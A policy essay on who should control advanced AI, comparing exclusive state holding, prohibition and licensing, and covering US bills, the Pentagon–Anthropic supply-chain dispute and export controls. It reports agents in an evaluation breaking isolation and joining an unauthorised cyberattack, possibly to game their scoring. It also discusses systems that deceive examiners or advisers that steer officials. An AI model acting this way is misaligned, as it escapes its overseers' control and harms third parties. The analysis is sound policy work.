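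Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, because few companies can make the best ones and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. But chips have many ordinary uses, and thousands of lawful data centres contain them. A building full of chips is therefore not a "red light" in the way that an unauthorised uranium mine would have been, and an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing. Nobody can judge a model's capability just by looking at its file, so someone would also have to run and test it.

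Weights are even harder to control because people can copy them. A government that owns ten kilograms of plutonium will notice the theft of one kilogram at its monthly inventory, but an inventory of files would not show that someone had copied one. The Commission's power to recall material would also be of little use for weights, since a laboratory could return a borrowed model and keep a copy.

Denaturing has no good equivalent in AI either. The consultants believed that removing the denaturant from nuclear fuel would take complex installations and considerable engineering skill, although they admitted that new methods might change this. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which serves a similar purpose, but someone who has the weights can often undo much of that training for a small fraction of what the original model cost.

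A public holder would therefore need to let others use a model without giving them a copy. It could keep the weights on its own computers and give hospitals or companies access over the internet, as most leading American developers do, and cut off any user who broke the rules. This works only if nobody, including the holder's own staff, steals the weights.

### How long exclusive holding could last

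Even perfect security would not keep a capability exclusive for long if other developers could reproduce it. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose a government takes sole possession of every model at least as capable as January's best closed system. If the gap holds, people abroad will be able to download a model about as capable as that system by May.

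The American planners of 1946 had much more time. Acheson's committee considered a nation with the industry, science and raw materials to develop atomic weapons within five years. It judged that the disclosures needed to begin negotiations might shorten that time by as much as a year. Even so, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats the loss of the American monopoly as inevitable, with international control only making it happen sooner.

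The government in the AI example could respond by raising its threshold every few months, so that it held only the newest systems. That would preserve a short lead but leave older systems in private hands. It could instead make it an offence to possess the downloaded models, but it would have to enforce the law against individuals and small firms, since running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. The remaining option is to persuade the governments of countries where open developers work to restrict publication. Because several leading open developers are Chinese, an American law on exclusive holding would need Chinese agreement to last.

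The four-month estimate is for general capability, and the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. It might also change if a state kept the best systems to itself. Open developers learn from the methods and outputs of closed models, so they could fall further behind without access to them. But a state monopoly might also push talented researchers towards open projects abroad.

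A short lead can still be useful. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a four-month lead gives defenders time to repair many of them before attackers get a comparable tool. This is why Anthropic gave Mythos first to companies responsible for critical software. A lead helps much less against biological weapons, because people cannot be made resistant to them in a few months. Keeping a given level of capability exclusive therefore only gains time, unless the countries that can build such systems agree to restrict it together.

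### If nobody can control the system

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the assumption that anyone would be directing a superintelligence. They argue that developers do not design an AI system's aims the way engineers design a bridge. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody knows how to ensure that the resulting system has the aims its makers intended. In their view, a system far more capable than people, with aims that nobody chose, would end up killing everyone, whether a ministry or a company owned it. *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accordingly argues against building superintelligence at all until there is a scientific consensus that it would not destroy us.

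Some invented numbers illustrate the objection. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody can control a certain system. If somebody can, there is a 20 per cent chance that a private holder will cause a catastrophe with it and a 5 per cent chance that a public holder will. The total risk is then 44 per cent under private holding (30 per cent, plus a fifth of the remaining 70) and 33.5 per cent under public holding. Public holding lowers the risk, but no choice of holder can bring it below 30 per cent without also lowering the chance that nobody can control the system. If that chance is close to 100 per cent, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the choice of holder makes little difference to the risk.

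An incident in July 2026 showed that a developer can lose control of systems it owns outright. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

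OpenAI had legal control of the agents throughout, but this did not keep them within their limits. The failure did not depend on OpenAI being a private company, and a government laboratory that ran the same test with the same precautions could have had the same result. The incident is weaker evidence that nobody could control a superintelligence, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, and METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

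Supporters of public holding can reply that an owner decides how a system is developed as well as what happens to it afterwards. The owner can postpone a training run, demand more tests, keep agents off the internet or abandon a design that behaves badly. A private company that does so may lose customers and investors to a faster rival, but a public body with no lawful rivals at home would not. In the example above, if the public holder waited until the chance of losing control had fallen from 30 to 10 per cent, the total risk would fall to 14.5 per cent, with most of the improvement coming from the wait.

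Barnett and Scher accept part of this reply, listing the centralised ability to put safeguards in place among the advantages of a US national project. They still rate its risk of losing control as high, because the project they have in mind is trying to beat other countries. The reply therefore works only for a holder willing to go slowly even if others do not. It also assumes that the holder can tell when it is safe to continue. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who thinks people can keep control by using AI to monitor AI, faces a similar difficulty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Barak's approach requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one. An exclusive public holder would have the authority to impose a cap within its own borders, but it would not know any better than Barak where to set it.

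Yudkowsky and Soares think development of advanced AI should stop for the foreseeable future. A public owner who agreed with them would use its exclusive rights to prevent anyone, including itself, from building the system. The rule on control would then have the same effect as a prohibition for as long as that owner stayed in charge.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also lose control by giving it to AI systems. In late November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies were objecting to the idea that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems, a view it described as common inside Anthropic. The argument for doing so resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that if an AI system is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters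 or curing diseases, more people will die if it isn't allowed to decide. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. In the full statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy. He says that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that a society should not give up self-determination in exchange, even if the promise is true. He distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he is often happy to automate.

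Mills relied partly on unnamed sources, and the critics she names run competing companies. Mowshowitz thinks the accusation largely reflects a line that OpenAI promotes, and he finds Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's public record. But the distinction between governing and doing tasks is less clear than the reply suggests. Deciding who receives what is a large part of government, and Mills notes that in a 2024 essay Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

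Some writers openly defend handing control to AI systems. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that these systems are likely to be more virtuous than people, better at making decisions, and quicker to handle the choices that a sudden acceleration in AI would force on everyone. Even if all of this were true, it would not by itself give the systems authority over people who never agreed to it. The claims would also be hard to check in advance, since a system that people could not control might behave well only until it no longer needed their approval.

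*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay on the same question, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and notes that either can happen without the other. An agency that lets an AI system decide thousands of small matters, but can stop the system and reverse what it did, has handed over decisions but little trust. Officials might instead sign every order themselves while relying on an AI adviser whose reasoning they can't follow. They would formally make the decisions, but a deceptive adviser could still steer them to whatever decisions it wanted.

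Public ownership does not prevent either kind of handover. A ministry could be the only body legally allowed to hold an advanced system, keep its weights secure, and still approve whatever the system recommended. A law meant to decide who directs advanced AI has to specify which decisions officials must make themselves, and give them enough time and information to refuse the system's advice. The design of new models is an obvious candidate for such a decision. Amodei says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude, its own model, to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and a public laboratory would have the same reason for caution.

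## Public holding compared with prohibition and licensing

A legislature that distrusts private control of advanced AI has two main alternatives to exclusive public holding. It can forbid everyone, including the state, to build the systems, or it can let companies build them under permits. American lawmakers put both options into a single bill in September 2026.

### What a prohibition would forbid

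The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call for a prohibition, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

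Either condition could hold without the other. Scientists might agree that a system was safe while most people still did not want it, perhaps because it would take their jobs. The signatories did not settle who would decide when to lift the ban, or whether the public means one country's or the world's. A vote in the United States would not show that anyone in Kenya had agreed to the risk. The buy-in condition resembles the legitimacy argument for public ownership, but it is more demanding. A government that built a superintelligence in its own laboratory without asking anyone would own the system on the public's behalf and still break the ban.

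Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have drafted a bill to ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

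What a ban would cover depends on its wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their plan, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas press reports on the bill they introduced mention only systems that exceed it. A ban on systems that match people would cover artificial general intelligence, which some people would say companies already sell. The list of precursors could cover present systems too. OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, so a court that read the list literally might find that OpenAI already possessed a banned system.

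The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would therefore permanently prohibit the most capable systems and require licences for the ones just below them.

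The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November, the Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wrote that a pause and a ban should top the party's agenda "on day 1". Common Dreams reported that later that month, after Alexandr Wang warned about a "handover" to AI, Sanders called on the new majority to pass the pause and the ban, along with a national moratorium on data centres.

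In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and say it is unclear what any AI legislation will look like. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither majority could override a presidential veto without Republican help. President Trump has already issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing before release, and at the United Nations in September he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill will also lapse when the outgoing Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

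### How governments could enforce a ban

The 2025 statement did not explain how to enforce a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a detailed design. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

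This limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under the agreement, people could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace them through supply records, power consumption, mandatory reports and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small firms and university departments but hardly any households. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant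 devices on the chips could later replace some inspections.

The most controversial part of the design is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take an eighty-first as many in four years, or about 1.2 × 10²². A few months later it would fall below 10²², the level under which nobody needs approval. Sixteen unmonitored chips could by then do what takes about 1,300 today. The coalition would have to either keep lowering its limits until it was monitoring home computers or stop people from finding better methods. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict the research, though they concede that doing so is normally a bad idea. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people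 have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

Another weakness of the design is that it controls training much more tightly than use. Scher and colleagues say that governments must act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would need more invasive checks to control how people run it. Wang said in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research. If a company finishes such a model before an agreement takes effect, a limit on new training will leave the most worrying system in use.

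### Licensing proposals and the laws nearest to them

Under a licensing law, a developer needs an official's approval before it can go ahead, and the official can refuse. An ordinary safety rule requires no such approval, but the state can punish the developer later if it breaks the rule.

OpenAI proposed something close to international licensing in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority over every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards, and restrict their deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three men suggested that companies could adopt parts of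 the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries could then make it law.

The three founders rejected a ban because they thought stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. That phrase fairly describes what Scher and colleagues propose. But OpenAI's plan would also need much of that surveillance, because an inspectorate with authority over every project above a threshold would have to find the projects that did not register.

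Other writers combine permits with fixed limits. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would have governments cap the computation used to train a model and the computation used to run it, partly through security features built into chips. A cap on running a model limits how fast it can work, which a cap on training does not. Below the caps, regulation would become stricter as systems became more dangerous. Developers of the riskiest systems would have to give extensive safety guarantees both before building them and before deploying them. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers of systems with all three would be liable for any harm, even without negligence, while makers of more limited systems could get protection from this rule.

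Existing laws stop short of licensing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to train a model or put it on sale. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 likewise regulates developers' conduct without requiring a permit.

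One reason to prefer duties to permits is that a regulator can't sensibly issue a permit without a test that a safe product would pass. Drug regulators have clinical trials, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. A regulator that approved a model would also share the blame if the model caused a disaster, whereas one that only enforces duties can blame the developer. Companies also dislike waiting for approval, since a delay of a few months can use up most of a model's commercial life.

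Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that September. The bill would require the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The department would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill would require officials to study nationalization but would not authorise anyone to carry it out. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

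The testing programme is not itself a licensing scheme, because a developer that took part could release its system whatever the tests found. Refusing to take part would bar the developer from releasing the system and bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban on deployment covers only access for people outside the company, so the developer could go on using a system that had done badly in the tests.

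### The regimes in four cases

The table compares a worldwide or national prohibition, a licensing law that covers both training and release, and exclusive public holding. It assumes that officials apply each competently.

| | Prohibition | Licensing | Exclusive public holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can control the system | Prevents it, if the limit is low enough | Depends on tests and on officials willing to refuse | Depends on tests and on a holder willing to wait |
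| The system gives its holder decisive power | Nobody has the power | A company has it | A government has it |
| A rival state builds anyway | The state has no comparable system | The state can call on private developers | The state has its own system |
| Someone steals or reproduces the weights | No new weights to steal, but old ones remain | Several holders to protect | One holder to protect |
| What officials must detect | Secret training, hidden chips, forbidden research | Unlicensed training, broken conditions, dangerous models | Private possession, misuse by the holder |
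| Whom the public must trust | Inspectors and foreign governments | Developers, testers and the regulator | The holder and its overseers |

Prohibition works best against a system that nobody can control, because it does not rely on anyone recognising the danger in a finished model. But the limit on training must be in the right place. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set their limit low.

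A licensing agency has to find the danger by testing, and a system that can deceive people may deceive its examiners. Approval may also come too late if it is required only for release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. The development plans in the Sanders–Casar bill would let officials demand precautions earlier. A public holder would have the same trouble with tests, but it could wait more easily because it would have no domestic rivals.

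The regimes differ most in how they handle a system that obeys its operator and gives that operator decisive power, enough to prevail over any opponent. Under licensing, the operator is a company, and a permit restrains it only while the state is strong enough to revoke the permit. A company with decisive power could ignore the revocation. Scher and colleagues think that on the current path perhaps one to ten people would control such a system. To prevent this, the licensing agency would have to refuse the permit before training began, and refusing every applicant would in effect be prohibition.

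Exclusive public holding gives the power to a government, which is an improvement only if someone can restrain that government. Prohibition keeps anyone from having the power, but it also denies people the cures and scientific discoveries that supporters of superintelligence expect.

A ban on superintelligence, which applies only above a high threshold, also does not limit the power that weaker systems already give their owners. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says there is no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the software. She may be wrong about superintelligence, but a government can watch its citizens or automate its weapons without it. Licensing and public stewardship can cover such uses of existing systems.

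The usual argument against a ban is that a rival state might build advanced AI anyway. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States and China could do the same for AI. This is a good reply to people who say no agreement is possible. But under his bill the American pause would begin before any agreement existed, and Casar acknowledges that some in the technology industry object to it for this reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up if the two countries stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere.

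For this reason they would also enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement. The coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls on chips, and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project by other means, possibly including sabotage or military force. Supporters of a global ban therefore have to weigh the risk of war.

Licensing and public holding both leave a state with advanced systems of its own if a rival breaks away. Under licensing it could turn to several companies, while under public holding it would depend on one laboratory, which might have chosen a poor approach. Either way, its capacity to respond may provoke the rival. A government that sees a foreign state laboratory training ever larger models can't easily tell whether the purpose is defence or domination. A verified ban reduces that suspicion, provided both sides believe the inspectors.

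A successful ban would leave no new weights to steal, although it could not recall the older models people have already downloaded. Under licensing, the risk of theft rises with the number of holders. If each of five licensed companies has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23 per cent. A single public holder would have to be more than four times as likely to lose its weights as any one of these companies before its risk exceeded that of all five together. It might attract more attacks, since everything worth stealing would be in one place, but it could also spend more on security than a company facing competition would.

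Exclusive holding and licensing in one country only gain time against developers abroad who reproduce a capability without stealing anything. A ban that enough countries joined could stop those developers, but only if the member countries also restricted research, for the reason Scher and colleagues give.

### What officials would have to find out

Public holding, prohibition and licensing all require officials to be able to find a secret data centre. They differ more in what officials do after finding one. OpenAI's warning about surveillance is therefore a weaker reason to prefer licensing than it first appears.

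Under a ban, inspectors need only show that a training run is above the limit, much as the planners of 1946 wanted any unauthorised uranium mine to count as a violation. Exclusive public holding makes private possession equally easy to judge within one country, but it helps foreign inspectors less because the public laboratory's lawful work could conceal work on weapons. Licensing requires the most judgement, because an official who finds a large training run must check whether the company has a permit, whether it is meeting the conditions, and whether the model is developing as the application described.

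A licensing regulator would rely on the company for much of the information behind its decisions. Casar objects to voluntary commitments that companies make according to their own tolerance for risk, and says no other industry works that way. Licensing meets only part of his objection. The developer could no longer choose its own standards, but it would still know far more about its model than the regulator. Public holding would bring that knowledge inside the state, but officials may have as much reason as a company to hide a failure.

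### Why the regimes need one another

Exclusive public holding includes a prohibition on private holding. The Sanders–Casar bill shows what that prohibition would have to cover. HK01 reports that the bill would forbid people to develop, possess or fund superintelligence, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would also ban acquiring and distributing it. If Congress added an exception for one public laboratory, the bill would create exclusive public holding.

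Congress might accidentally exempt the government from a ban on superintelligence. In their summary, Sanders and Casar say that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy a superintelligent system. American courts ordinarily presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. "Entity" may be broad enough to cover a federal agency, but legislators who want a true prohibition would be wise to name the armed forces and the intelligence services. Otherwise the government could claim to be exempt.

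A prohibition may also need a holder. The signatories of the 2025 statement would lift theirs once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and some of the evidence may have to come from experiments on systems near or above the limit. Scher and colleagues list "a globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for ending their agreement. If the ban has an exception for approved research, somebody has to keep the resulting weights, decide who may run them, and destroy them if necessary. A private company in this position would have a legally protected monopoly, which is a strong reason to give the exception to a public body, although a company could do the work under contract.

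A licensing system can include a ban at the top of the scale, as in Aguirre's scheme, where no permit allows a developer to exceed the caps. A country could let anyone build small models, license larger ones, and either reserve the largest for a public laboratory or ban them. The choice between public holding and prohibition would then concern only the largest models. The country could also replace a ban with a public project over time, and later issue private licences, as the United States did for nuclear fuel.

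Enforcement can give the state possession of AI systems even if nobody intends it to own them. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Tom's Guide, the intellectual property and assets connected with a violation could be subject to forfeiture, and the new department could order a dangerous system to be modified or disabled. A government that took a banned model this way would own it until it destroyed it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could require a developer to hand over its code, training data and model weights for testing. With enough computers, the Department of Energy could then run a frontier model without owning the model or any part of the company.

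## Government control without ownership

A government department that can demand a company's model weights for testing has some of an owner's power without owning any of the company. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research organisation Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI mostly in this way, one rule or contract at a time, as its national security concerns grew. They called this process soft nationalization, and were forecasting it rather than recommending it.

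### Why Cheng and Katzke expected no takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast at the time. He expected the US government to merge the laboratories into a single state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Cheng and Katzke thought American officials would not want this, because those officials believed that competition between private firms had put the United States ahead. A merger would also have been very hard to carry out. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI teams were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. To include chips, the government would also have needed to bring in Nvidia, then worth $3 trillion.

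Their main argument, though, was that the government did not need to own the companies. It cares mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and what China can obtain, and it can set rules on those while leaving ordinary commercial products alone.

The argument that a full takeover would be too difficult is weaker than the argument that it is unnecessary. A Congress that believed a laboratory was about to lose control of a superintelligence would probably find the money and change the law. Cheng and Katzke partly concede this. They call full takeover a last resort, and in one of their scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys out a biotechnology start-up whose software makes it easy to design lethal viruses.

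They listed thirteen sets of levers, each running from mild to severe. The table merges some that are closely related.

| Lever | Mild form | Severe form | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Access to monitoring data | Officials stationed in the laboratory | Knowledge, but no decisions |
| Management | Government advisers | Power to approve or appoint executives | A say in who runs the company |
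| Joint projects | Single contracts | Merging AI teams into a federal agency | A say in what the company builds |
| Limits on development | Reports on large training runs | A ban above a threshold | Control over whether a model exists |
| Limits on customers and uses | Reports on both | The government as sole distributor | Control over who uses a model, and for what |
| Limits on compute | A register of chips | State ownership of the main data centres | Control over who can train and run models |
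| Staff and information | Security clearances | Conscripted researchers, state-owned inventions | Control over who learns the methods |
| Security and containment | Reports of incidents | A federal off switch | Control over how a model is guarded and whether it keeps running |
| Finance | Special taxes | Shares, up to a full buyout | Income, and votes if the shares carry them |

The list is too broad for the label "soft nationalization". Banks and drug companies routinely report to regulators, but few people would call them partly nationalized. The term better fits the more severe measures, where officials start to make decisions that directors would otherwise make. Shares and buyouts transfer ownership, so they are not soft nationalization in the strict sense.

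### What American law already allows

Procurement is the simplest means of control. A government that buys a model can set contract terms on security, updates and permitted uses, and can refuse a supplier that won't accept them. Two U.S. statutes go further by letting officials exclude a supplier they find to be a supply-chain risk, even if its product would reach them through another contractor. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers military purchasing, and the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers federal agencies more widely. Neither statute stops the company from selling the same model to everyone else.

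The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to fill orders for goods and services needed for national defence before other orders, and to collect information from industry. President Biden used the power to collect information in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The power to prioritise orders is harder to apply to AI. The government can make a company that sells a model serve the Pentagon first, but it is much less clear that the Act lets the government force the company to build a different product, such as a version of the model without its restrictions.

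Export controls rest on a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send listed goods, software and technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A rule of January 2025 would have covered the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Officials have also used licences to raise money. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. This gave the government a kind of income right without owning shares, though critics asked whether the payment was a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

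The government decides who may see its secrets through security clearances, and courts rarely second-guess a refusal. A laboratory that wants classified work needs cleared staff and approved premises. But the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own research normally falls outside it. The exception is nuclear weapons design, which the law restricts no matter who produced the information. Congress would have to pass a similar law before officials could classify a private discovery about AI training.

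The government's power to test models before release is the weakest of the five. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the testing under Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, as voluntary and run by the National Security Agency. An executive order directs agencies, and without a statute behind it, it cannot oblige a private company to hand over a model. A company may still find it hard to refuse, because the government also buys from it and decides on its export licences.

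### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon held that a seller should not dictate what the military does with a tool it has acquired, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

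In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, when the company did not agree by his deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, he instead wrote on social media that no military contractor could do business with it. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes both posts. The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March and invoked both § 3252 and FASCSA. In its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) treats these as separate authorities.

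Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the § 3252 designation on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). On 27 August she ruled for the company on four of its five claims, finding that officials had punished it for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond. She also pointed out that Hegseth's earlier plan to compel supply treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a saboteur. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, nevertheless announced that the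 company was still a designated risk.

He could say so because the FASCSA designation was still in force. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington had declined to pause it, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of them. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic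 could tamper with the model after delivery. The judges found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. On 20 November, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rehears the case, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use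 it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

The majority's reasoning applies to every AI developer, since each one shapes what its model will and won't do and can send updates. Anthropic says the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Lin had made a related point in August, writing that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If a private developer's influence over its own model is itself the danger, no contract can remove that danger, and a government that took it seriously would want to train its own models.

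The military could probably have accepted the two restrictions themselves. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, which is close to what Anthropic asked for. The contracts may differ from Anthropic's request in ways OpenAI's summary leaves out, especially in who judges whether a use breaks the terms. Still, the dispute seems to have been at least as much about who would decide how the technology could be used as about what the military wanted to do with it.

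### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Export controls gave officials a much faster result. In 2026 an export-control action suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days, after reports of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic has since released two successors.

An export rule can interrupt domestic sales of AI when a company sells access over the internet. A manufacturer can stop shipments abroad and keep supplying domestic customers, but an online AI company often cannot tell which of its users are foreign or where they are, and its own staff may include foreign nationals. If one mistake could bring heavy penalties, the safe course is to switch the model off for everyone until the matter is settled.

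If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, an eighteen-day suspension uses up around 15 per cent of the time in which a closed model has no free equivalent. That delay may be justified if it closes a dangerous gap in the model's safeguards. But Congress wrote the export statute to keep technology from foreign rivals, and the statute contains no standard for deciding when a product is safe enough for Americans.

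### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

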